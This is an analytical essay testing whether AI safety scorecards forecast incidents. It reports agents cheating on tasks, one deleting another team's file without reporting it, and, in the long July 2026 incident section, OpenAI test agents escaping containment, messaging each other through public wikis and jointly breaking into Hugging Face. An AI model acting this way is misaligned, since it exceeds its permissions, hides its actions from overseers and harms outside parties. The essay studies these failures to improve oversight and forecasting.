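The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is the fourth edition of a twice-yearly scorecard. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance graded the companies from A to F.

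| Domain | Indicators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Experiments on whether a model helps people cause harm |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Measurable thresholds that trigger a response |
| Existential safety | 4 | Monitoring of models used inside the company |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Quality of the whistleblowing policy |
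| Information sharing | 10 | Publishing the standing instructions given to a chatbot |

Reviewers grade only the domains they know well, and each decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. Preparedness for extreme risks therefore counts for one sixth of the total, the same as information sharing, so a company can make up for poor preparation by being open about other things.

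The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture, one of the better-tested signals in other industries. It also can't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this information.

### Scores since Winter 2025

The table compares the Summer 2026 scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The maximum score is 4.3, which is an A+.

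| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Summer 2026 grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | F |
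| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | | F |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, crossing a boundary at 2.3 (it is still a C+ in the report's text). xAI's score dropped by 0.52, and its grade fell from D to F, which is also a single step if one ignores the D- in between.

The top three companies have kept the same order since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), when they scored 2.64, 2.10 and 1.76. Scores lower in the ranking are less stable. DeepSeek's rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47 within a year. Its practices may have changed, but the latest edition of the index also added two indicators of current harm and a new reviewer. A score that changes this much in a year is a poor basis for a forecast, though even stable scores would not prove that the index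 predicts anything.

A domain grade can also rise when a company drops a safety commitment. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the edition that covered the removal of its pause promise. One reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But reviewers found Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine companies', and credited its named responsible officer and outside reviews. The better grade could have misled someone who wanted to know only whether Anthropic would stop training a dangerous model.

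### The existential safety grades

The existential safety domain comes closest to measuring readiness. Its four indicators cover a company's strategy for extreme risks, its controls on models used internally, its published safety research and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+, up from a D in Winter 2025. Google DeepMind stayed at D, and the other six companies got an F.

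A forecaster can't use six identical grades to tell those companies apart. Meta and Mistral both failed, although reviewers noted that Meta had started to engage with the risks of advanced AI while Mistral's leaders consistently played them down. The grades are low partly because the standard is demanding. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said in the institute's press release for the previous edition that he wanted proof that companies could reduce the yearly chance of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). No developer is close to proving that, so a reviewer who applies such a standard will fail nearly everyone.

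The reviewers said even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy". Those three did better than the rest because they had published more relevant research and given more support to outside researchers. Scores in this domain therefore depend heavily on research output, which is still an untested signal.

Anthropic and OpenAI have the same grade for existential safety, so Anthropic's overall lead doesn't show that it is better prepared for advanced systems. The lead comes mainly from governance (B against C), current harms (B- against C) and information sharing (B+ against B-).

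### Missing replies and hidden disagreements

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey and also took the top five places in the index. If replying were unrelated to a company's score, the chance of this happening would be 1 in 126.

Careful companies may simply be more willing to answer questions. But replying can also raise a score directly, because one of the 37 indicators is whether the company completed the survey. Nearly half of the questions concern whistleblowing policies, which many companies don't publish, so a company that doesn't reply may get no credit for a good policy. xAI had taken part before but didn't reply this time, and its governance grade fell from D to F and its information-sharing grade from C to D. Reviewers also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The published grades don't show how much of the drop was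 due to the missing reply.

Disclosure can also draw criticism. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of new models, and it said that some of this testing finished only after broad internal use had begun. The Future of Life Institute then advised it to assess those risks earlier. Other companies may do the same or worse, but they avoided this criticism by not disclosing their practices.

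Another indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely. The statement is one of the institute's own projects. A company could have good safeguards and still disagree with the ban, so this indicator partly measures agreement with the organisation doing the grading.

The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, which makes it hard to tell how much the panel agreed. A company could average a C in a domain because every reviewer gave it a C, or because half gave it an A and half an F. The written comments show some disagreement. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the lack of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. The reviewers also did not consider the same factors for every company. Several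 companies had taken up military work, but the reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic.

A rough calculation shows why the spread of reviewers' grades matters. Suppose five reviewers grade each domain, and their grades typically differ from the average by one full letter, or 1.0. If those differences are independent, the choice of reviewers alone would typically shift a company's overall score by about 0.2. That is far more than the top three companies' scores changed between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, but far less than the 1.36 gap between Google DeepMind and xAI. The index would then distinguish leaders from low scorers fairly well, but would be poor at showing whether a leader had improved. The institute could replace these assumed numbers with real ones by publishing the range of grades in each domain, without naming the reviewers.

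### Scoring what companies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, mostly by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored only the text of twelve companies' safety frameworks. It used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers published a quotation and an explanation for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check them.

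Anthropic scored 34 per cent and OpenAI 33 per cent, followed by G42, an Emirati company, at 24 per cent. Meta scored 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best-scoring commitment on every criterion would have reached 54 per cent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without inventing new methods.

The study and the Future of Life Institute's index rank Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI in the same order. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the index uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence in the safety frameworks domain. The two differ on Meta, which narrowly beat Google DeepMind in the study but scored well below it in the index. The study assesses written commitments, and Meta's framework earns marks there for describing specific ways a model could cause a catastrophe. AI Lab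 Watch, an older scorecard that also considers research and reports on individual models, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

Three of the study's criteria concern risk culture: whether leaders emphasise risk, whether attention to risk is part of everyday work, and whether staff can speak up. On the second criterion, eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, receiving 75 per cent for commitments such as regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. Anthropic received 50 per cent for mandatory security training.

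xAI also received 50 per cent, partly for saying that it might ask employees for their views on future developments in AI. That is a different question from whether managers put safety first, which is what the surveys at chemical and nuclear plants tried to measure. Nor does a promise to hold a survey reveal what employees would answer.

The scores for speaking up show most clearly how companies' promises can differ from their practice. Anthropic and G42 received 90 per cent, xAI 75 per cent and OpenAI 25 per cent. OpenAI had a whistleblowing policy, but its framework, unlike xAI's, did not promise to protect people who spoke up. Yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who considered companies' structure and record as well as their policies, gave xAI an F for governance and OpenAI a C.

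The researchers acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down. They also suggest that companies outside the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42's third place needs particular caution because SaferAI helped to write its framework, which the researchers disclose.

Scoring against fixed criteria has one advantage for forecasting, which is that it can detect small changes in a company's commitments. When xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments during the study, its scores on those criteria fell. A panel that gives one overall impression of a company could easily miss such a change. But a company can also easily raise a score that depends on wording by rewriting its commitments. The Future of Life Institute lists ways for each company to improve its future scores "with relatively modest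 effort". Some of its suggestions, such as an independent audit, would require real changes, while others could mostly produce new documents.

### How quickly do bank examiners' grades go stale?

There have been too few AI failures to test these scorecards properly, but American regulators have long graded thousands of banks, many of which have failed. Examiners visit a bank, inspect its loans and records, and give it a CAMEL rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), based on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. They see far more than an outside panel that reads public documents, so their ratings should be better forecasts.

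*A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (Cole and Gunther, 1995) compared examiners' CAMEL ratings with a statistical model based on banks' published quarterly accounts, testing how well each separated banks that later failed from banks that survived. When a bank's last examination was more than two quarters old, the model usually predicted more accurately whether the bank would survive.

The model's main advantage was that it could use new figures every quarter, while a grade stayed the same until the next examination. Cole and Gunther concluded that regulators should use both. Examinations also help keep the accounts accurate, and a model based on false accounts would be of little use.

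By early December 2026, the evidence behind the Summer 2026 index was six months old, the age at which bank grades began to predict less accurately than the model. AI companies' grades may become outdated at a different rate, but there is little reason to expect them to last longer, because since 3 June OpenAI has merged its safety and research organisations, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed training. The chemical company's survey scores became outdated even sooner than the bank grades.

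AI regulators don't yet get anything like the quarterly accounts that banks file. To provide an equivalent, developers would have to report figures such as skipped tests and the time taken to fix serious faults in the same form every quarter, and someone would have to check them.

### Do better grades go with less cheating?

Independent tests of new models are the nearest existing substitute. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker publishes results from 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

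*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The index's evidence dates from June and the cheating rates from the end of the year, so comparing them tests whether companies with better grades later released models that cheated less. The table uses each company's lowest reported rate. The rates for Anthropic and xAI come from a Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

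| Company | Index score | Rank | Lowest reported cheating rate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 1 |
| Google | 2.01 | 3 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 3 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 4 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 4 |

A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for the same order. The calculation uses the squared difference between each company's two ranks. Here the squares are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 2. With four companies, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (4 × 15) = 0.8.

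A rank correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence here because four companies can be ranked in only 24 ways. One of those orders matches the index exactly, and three others differ from it only by swapping two neighbours, which gives 0.8. If cheating were unrelated to the index, a correlation of at least 0.8 would still appear in 4 of the 24 orders, or 17 per cent of the time. Even a perfect match would happen by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

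The result also depends on the choice of Google model. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs. Using it instead of Gemini 4 Neon puts Google last, behind xAI, and lowers the correlation to 0.6. Five of the 24 possible orderings of the companies would give a correlation at least that high. The gap between the two Google models is larger than the gap between OpenAI and xAI, and a scorecard that gives each company a single grade can't show differences between models from the same company.

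It is reasonable to judge a company by either its best model or its worst. The best shows what the company can achieve, and the worst shows what it is willing to release. Someone choosing an agent for their own business should instead look up the model they plan to use.

Adding a company can make the index look better. InternetUA reported that Z.ai's models were among the worst cheaters, though not as bad as Grok 4.7. If Z.ai's lowest cheating rate was above Gemini 4 Neon's, Z.ai would rank fourth of five on both lists, and the correlation would rise to 0.9. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders agree that well, so the result would be statistically significant by the usual standard. But with Gemini 3.8 Flash as Google's entry, the correlation is 0.6 again. An analyst who picked the companies and models after seeing the results could report either a success or a failure.

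The order of the top two is also uncertain. In Gray Swan's test, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent, so the 3.3-percentage-point difference between Anthropic and OpenAI could come from a single scenario.

Another test ranked OpenAI and Anthropic in the opposite order. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported how often five models tried to cheat on hacking tasks. According to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), the rates for three OpenAI models ranged from 11.4 to 14.1 per cent, compared with 7.8 and 9.1 per cent for two Anthropic models. This test used older models and a different kind of task, so both results could be right. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the AI monitor used to detect cheating may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. If it missed more of one company's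 cheating than the other's, the order could also be wrong.

Cheating rates measure the safety of current products, so even a strong correlation with the index would not show that it predicts readiness for advanced systems. Current cheating and readiness may still be connected. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that small-scale cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. In research that Anthropic published in August, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, which supports this view. But a developer could train its agents to stop cheating on ordinary office tasks without learning how to supervise a system whose work people can't check.

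A fairer test would cover all nine companies in the index and set the rule for choosing models before the results come out. The analyst should also check whether the models' general ability predicts cheating as well as the safety grades do, because Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks mostly track ability. If it does, a forecaster could skip the safety grades and look at which company has the strongest model.

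## Did these signals foretell the July 2026 OpenAI incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published an account of what its staff had noticed beforehand and how they responded. Companies rarely publish such accounts, and this one allows a rough test of whether outsiders could have foreseen the incident and whether the signals distinguished OpenAI from its rivals.

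### Three warnings in six weeks

The trouble began during training, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In May, agents that were supposed to work separately started leaving messages for one another, and some reached the internet without permission. The table shows what staff noticed and how they responded.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
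| Late May | One team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None that OpenAI describes |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI opened a security incident and rebuilt the service; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
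| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, about six weeks after the first observation and two weeks after the June alert. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

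The responders on 27 June already knew about the message board, but eight days later the leaders responsible for the new incident did not know that it existed or why it mattered. The officials who approved Challenger's launch were similarly unaware of the restriction on it. Staff fixed the weaknesses they had found, but agents were back on the internet about a day after the tests resumed.

Acting in late May might have achieved more than acting in late June. The model that led the attack was still in training between those dates, and training sometimes rewarded it for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to do the same in its hacking tests. Stopping one test on 27 June would not have undone that training, and the agents might have found another way out later, as they did after the July repairs.

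OpenAI concedes in its summary of the incident that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report published the same day says only that they "could have" done so.

### The monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere

OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The company used it on many of its main reinforcement learning runs and most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these hacking tests. The tests also lacked several protections that OpenAI's customers get, such as instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions.

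Removing some of these made sense because the tests were meant to measure how well the models could hack, and they can't do that if a model refuses to hack. But reading an agent's reasoning doesn't stop it from completing a test, so this doesn't explain why monitoring was missing.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company has since improved its detection of this kind of behaviour using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff had already noticed the misconduct twice before the end of June.

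The new escalation rules address that problem more directly. The monitoring system now pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds, and on rules about which teams must be involved.

On 27 June, staff needed a reason to stop the test, whereas the new rule would require a reason to let it continue. Responders that day had confirmed that the agents were misbehaving, so they would have had to pause the test if the alert had counted as severe enough. Outsiders can't yet tell how often staff follow the rule, but OpenAI could publish the number of severe alerts each quarter and the share that led to a pause.

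### What outsiders knew on 30 June

A fair test can use only what was public before the break-in. That rules out the July merger of OpenAI's safety and research teams, the dispute over its preparedness team, the training pause and the October dismissals. It also rules out the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute published in July.

| Signal | Public by 30 June 2026 | What it suggested |
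|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Two safety teams closed in 2024; about 14 of some 30 AGI safety staff gone, by a former employee's count | Less capacity to prepare for stronger models |
| Research output | A March 2026 post on how OpenAI monitored its own coding agents | OpenAI was watching its agents closely |
| Decision records | One late and one missing safety report in 2025; a framework that allowed weaker safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without them | Rules might give way under competition |
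| Safety leaders | Public criticism from Leike and Brundage; several changes of preparedness head | Warnings might carry little weight with executives |

Outsiders had some reason to worry about OpenAI, but not about the security of its tests in particular, because the safety staff who left in 2024 had worked on long-term risks. OpenAI has not said which team noticed the agents in May or whether it was short of staff, so outsiders cannot tell whether those departures contributed to the incident.

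The research signal would have been falsely reassuring. *A provider published its internal alignment-monitoring dashboard* (2026), by EverythingThreads, called the March post candid and noted that OpenAI had included its internal dashboards. A reader could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI was good at catching misbehaving agents. OpenAI did monitor its coding agents, but the post was not evidence that it monitored its hacking tests the same way.

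Decision records were more mixed than the table suggests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved in the break-in, which METR carried out before the model's release and published in June. Letting outsiders test a model before release is usually a good sign.

The worrying signs were also old, with most of the departures and public criticism dating from 2024. Suppose that at the start of each quarter from July 2024, an outsider had predicted that OpenAI's models would break into another company's systems that quarter. On the public record so far, the prediction would have been wrong at least seven times in a row. A sign that stays the same for two years is little help in predicting when a serious failure will happen, even if one eventually follows.

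The Winter 2025 index, the latest at the time, ranked OpenAI second of eight companies and gave it the same existential safety grade as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Someone who relied on it would have expected trouble at xAI or DeepSeek sooner than at OpenAI.

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped a test environment and reached the internet (Tech Newsday, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing*, 2026). It was the most visible such escape before the OpenAI incident. Researchers had told the model to try to escape, so this showed its ability more than a tendency to misbehave. Still, an outsider who looked only for precursors would probably have expected an incident at Anthropic.

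The closest thing to a correct forecast was METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which covered the whole industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in February and March. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without anyone's knowledge or permission. It thought the agents could not yet keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down, but expected their ability to do so to become more plausible within months. In July, OpenAI's agents ran without their developer's knowledge, and OpenAI stopped them once it understood what was happening.

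Readers could not have learned from METR's report which company to worry about. METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend or that mattered little to its conclusions. It needed the companies' cooperation, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out.

### Break-ins at other developers

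OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of hacking tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and announced on 30 July that its models had also broken into real systems. Meta became the third company to report such an event, according to Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Google confirmed its own cases in September.

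| Company | Winter 2025 index score | When it happened | How it came to light | Date public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | From January 2026 | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July; one more case later |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | July 2026 | An internal alert on 19 July | 21 July |
| Google | 2.08 | May 2026 | Google knew by July and confirmed it when a newspaper asked | 18 September |
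| Meta | 1.10 | Not disclosed | The Information reported it and Meta confirmed it | 5 August |

The three highest-ranked companies in the index all had at least one break-in. Good safety practices are unlikely to have caused the break-ins. These companies also have some of the strongest models and run many hacking tests, and some searched their records and published what they found. The programmer Simon Willison keeps a running list of such events, which as of 10 October included none at xAI or DeepSeek, two companies with much lower scores (Willison, 2026). xAI and DeepSeek may have had no break-ins, or they may not have looked for any.

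Several of the break-ins also involved the same contractor, Irregular, which runs hacking tests for AI developers. These were the cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta, and a separate one with an OpenAI model. In several of them, a mistake in setting up the test left the model connected to the internet. None of the four families of signals covers how well a developer checks its contractors.

OpenAI's case was more serious than its rivals' in some respects. Its agents defeated security measures meant to contain them, and many of them worked together. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, identified about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). In each of Anthropic's incidents, the agents worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt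 to hide what they had done. Someone who had singled out OpenAI because of its departures and disputes would therefore have been right about the worst case, though a random choice among the four companies would have had a one-in-four chance of being right too.

Anthropic didn't notice its earliest incident, from January, until August, whereas OpenAI's staff noticed misconduct and failed to act on it. Anthropic's first search also missed the January incident. A later search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release testing had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Outside graders can hardly be expected to find a problem that those tests missed.

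Between 25 and 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 attempts at two hacking exercises and found 19 in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Most of the reported cases involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which created fake accounts to try to get malicious code into a real software project. The institute found no evidence of real harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards, so the test is little evidence of how well Anthropic or OpenAI contains its own models. But it suggests that a developer with the best overall safety grade can still produce a model that behaves badly in such conditions.

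The known break-ins at all four companies took place in 2026, when models had become good enough at hacking to succeed. That greater ability, tests without the usual safeguards, and a shared contractor explain much of the pattern, even leaving aside differences in staffing or leadership. Those differences might still explain why OpenAI's incident grew as large as it did.

### Were the precursors a better sign?

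The events inside OpenAI in May and June were much better warnings than anything in the public record. They involved the same behaviour on the same systems, weeks before the break-in, and staff could have acted on them. The fires and leaks at Texas City were similarly specific warnings.

But many precursors lead to nothing serious. METR's report documented 44 incidents in which agents at the major developers broke rules, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR judged that agents routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people when a task was hard. Someone on call during a hacking test also expects activity that looks like hacking. The decision on 27 June may have looked better at the time, to someone who had dealt with many harmless alerts, than it does now, though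 OpenAI hasn't said how many there were.

Counting precursors would also favour companies that don't look for them. OpenAI had at least three warnings on record by early July, while Anthropic had overlooked several incidents. A better measure is how long news of misconduct takes to reach someone with the authority to stop the work. At OpenAI, the leaders handling the 5 July incident still did not know about the message board 40 days after a team first learned of it. Comparable figures from Anthropic, Google and Meta would show whether 40 days is unusual.

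Outsiders could not have calculated that figure in June because OpenAI did not disclose the May observation or the 27 June alert until 26 August. The company had quickly reported an ordinary attack through shared software, publishing *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) on 13 May, but it did not show the same openness about its own agents' misconduct.

Some evidence was nevertheless public. From 24 May, agents posted messages on a German website for software developers, as Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. A moderator noticed the messages on 2 June and deleted what looked like spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits between 16 June and 22 June, when they stopped. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents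 took over a wiki* (2026).

Nobody outside the company publicly connected those messages with OpenAI until researchers searched for traces of AI agents and published their findings on 4 September. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers then found more affected sites. If someone had recognised the messages in June, outsiders would have had a more specific warning than any departure or safety grade could give.

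It is still unclear when OpenAI learned about the German website. Reuters reported that officials had known for weeks before the researchers published, and that some staff had met resistance, including from legal advisers, when they tried to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. The company has acknowledged that it did not disclose the episode, and in September it promised to publish rules for reporting misconduct by its models.

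Outsiders could compare such rules across companies and check whether later reports follow them. The rules would matter most for models that a company never releases. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a model goes on the market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only.

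### How much can one incident prove?

The case for watching how companies handle precursors relies partly on OpenAI's account of its own mistakes. Its admissions are more believable because they make it look bad, but OpenAI also chose what to leave out. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the outside investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and examined events from 26 June to 13 July, so their work can't confirm what happened after the team's observation in late May.

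The other companies have published less about who knew what. Google, for example, has not explained how word of its break-ins spread inside the company between May and July, so its staff may have escalated the problem within hours or overlooked it for weeks. Without such details, we cannot test whether companies that respond faster to small incidents have fewer large ones.

One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her, even though METR had warned about unauthorised agents in May. A forecaster who claims the signs were obvious should be able to show a prediction from before 11 July that named OpenAI and described this kind of failure.

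The list of affected companies is also provisional. Google decided its cases did not need public disclosure because its model had done no harm and had stopped each time it detected that the target was real. If the Wall Street Journal had not asked about them, Google would have appeared in this comparison as a company with no break-ins.

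## How far should a signal move a forecast?

In June 2026, someone watching OpenAI could have listed several worrying signs without knowing how much each should change their forecast. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, lets them calculate this from two numbers. The first is how likely a bad outcome seemed before the sign appeared. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the sign appears when a bad outcome follows than when one doesn't.

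### Bayes' rule with invented numbers

The rule is simplest to state in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 10 per cent chance is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or odds of 1 to 9.

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a developer has a 10 per cent chance of a major accident within a few years, which is odds of 1/9. Suppose also that a warning sign, such as half the safety team leaving, appears at 70 per cent of developers heading for an accident and at 40 per cent of the others. The likelihood ratio is 70 ÷ 40, or 1.75. If the sign appears, the odds rise to 1/9 × 1.75, or 0.194, which is a chance of 0.194 ÷ 1.194, or about 16 per cent. If the sign is absent, the ratio is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5, and the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

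The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary developers. Of the 100 that will have an accident, 70 show the sign. Of the other 900, 360 do. So 430 developers show the sign, and only 70 of them will have an accident.

Doctors use this method to interpret medical tests. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) calls the effect of a ratio between 1 and 2 "minimal" and treats ratios above 10 as often conclusive. It describes an eye scan with a ratio of 20. That ratio raises a typical patient's chance of glaucoma from 2.5 per cent to only about 34 per cent, so a doctor would still want more evidence. BP's auditors found leadership problems in 28 of 35 businesses, so as a warning of which business would have a disaster, those problems had a ratio of at most 1.3.

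A forecast depends as much on the starting chance as on the sign. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of two men with the same positive blood test for prostate cancer. The result raises the estimated chance of cancer from 80 per cent to about 98 per cent for an 80-year-old, and from 0.5 per cent to about 5 per cent for a 25-year-old. The table applies the invented warning sign to developers with different starting chances.

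| Chance before looking | If the sign is present | If the sign is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 16% | 5% |
| 30% | 43% | 18% |

Nobody knows which row describes a real AI developer. Two forecasters can agree completely about a wave of resignations and still disagree about the danger because they started in different rows. Parikh and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with several reasonable starting points to see whether the conclusion changes.

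### Counting the same evidence twice

A second sign with the same ratio would raise the chance from 16 to 25 per cent if it is independent of the first. The two signs are independent if developers with the first are no more likely than those without it to show the second, both among developers heading for an accident and among those that are not. Four such signs in total would bring the chance to about 51 per cent.

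If the second sign always accompanies the first, the chance stays at 16 per cent. For example, a newspaper may report that six researchers have left, a former colleague may post the same news, and a scorecard may then lower the company's grade because of it. A forecaster who multiplied the odds by 1.75 for each of these would arrive at 37 per cent by counting the same departures three times.

Most real signs fall in between. Suppose that, among developers already showing the first sign, the second appears at 80 per cent of those heading for an accident and at 60 per cent of the others. The second sign then has a likelihood ratio of 1.33 and raises the chance of an accident from 16 to about 21 per cent. Many signals at AI developers probably overlap in this way, since they can share a cause.

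### Where could the numbers come from?

The figures of 70 and 40 per cent are invented, and estimating real ones would require data on many accidents. Suppose a researcher found ten developers that had a major accident and ten that did not, and saw the sign at seven of the first group and four of the second. The estimated ratio would again be 1.75, but its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.7 to 4.1. A forecast that started at 10 per cent could then move to anywhere between 8 and 32 per cent, so the researcher couldn't be sure that the sign should raise the forecast at all.

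Another approach is to ask people how much a sign would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute did this between May 2022 and October 2023 for forecasts of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Its researchers interviewed 24 people, turned their suggested warning signs into 75 questions, and asked eight skilled forecasters how far each answer would shift their estimate. The researchers scored each question as a percentage of the most information any question could provide, taking into account how likely the event was. The top question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, scored 6.3 per cent. None of the ten questions in the published comparison concerned a particular company's staff or management.

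The forecasters' answers are opinions, and people can disagree even about whether an event should raise or lower a forecast. A handful of experts thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if, by 2030, AI systems had done something like freeze many people's assets or keep them from voting. A reader objected that such a shock might frighten governments into acting. The researchers replied that a similar group in another study had lowered its forecast in the event of escalating deaths or damage, mostly for that reason.

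### Nine developers and one accident

Suppose one of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index has a major accident, and it is the one with the lowest score. That alone would not show that the index predicts accidents. Even if the scores were unrelated to risk and each developer was equally likely to have the accident, it would happen at the lowest-ranked one 1 time in 9, and at one of the bottom three a third of the time.

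A good index could also look useless. If the lowest-ranked company had three times the risk of each of the other eight, an accident would happen there 3 times in 11, or 27 per cent of the time. The other 73 per cent of the time, it would happen at another company, and critics would say that the index had failed. One accident is too little evidence to judge an index, and the comparison of four companies' grades with their models' cheating rates also had too few cases.

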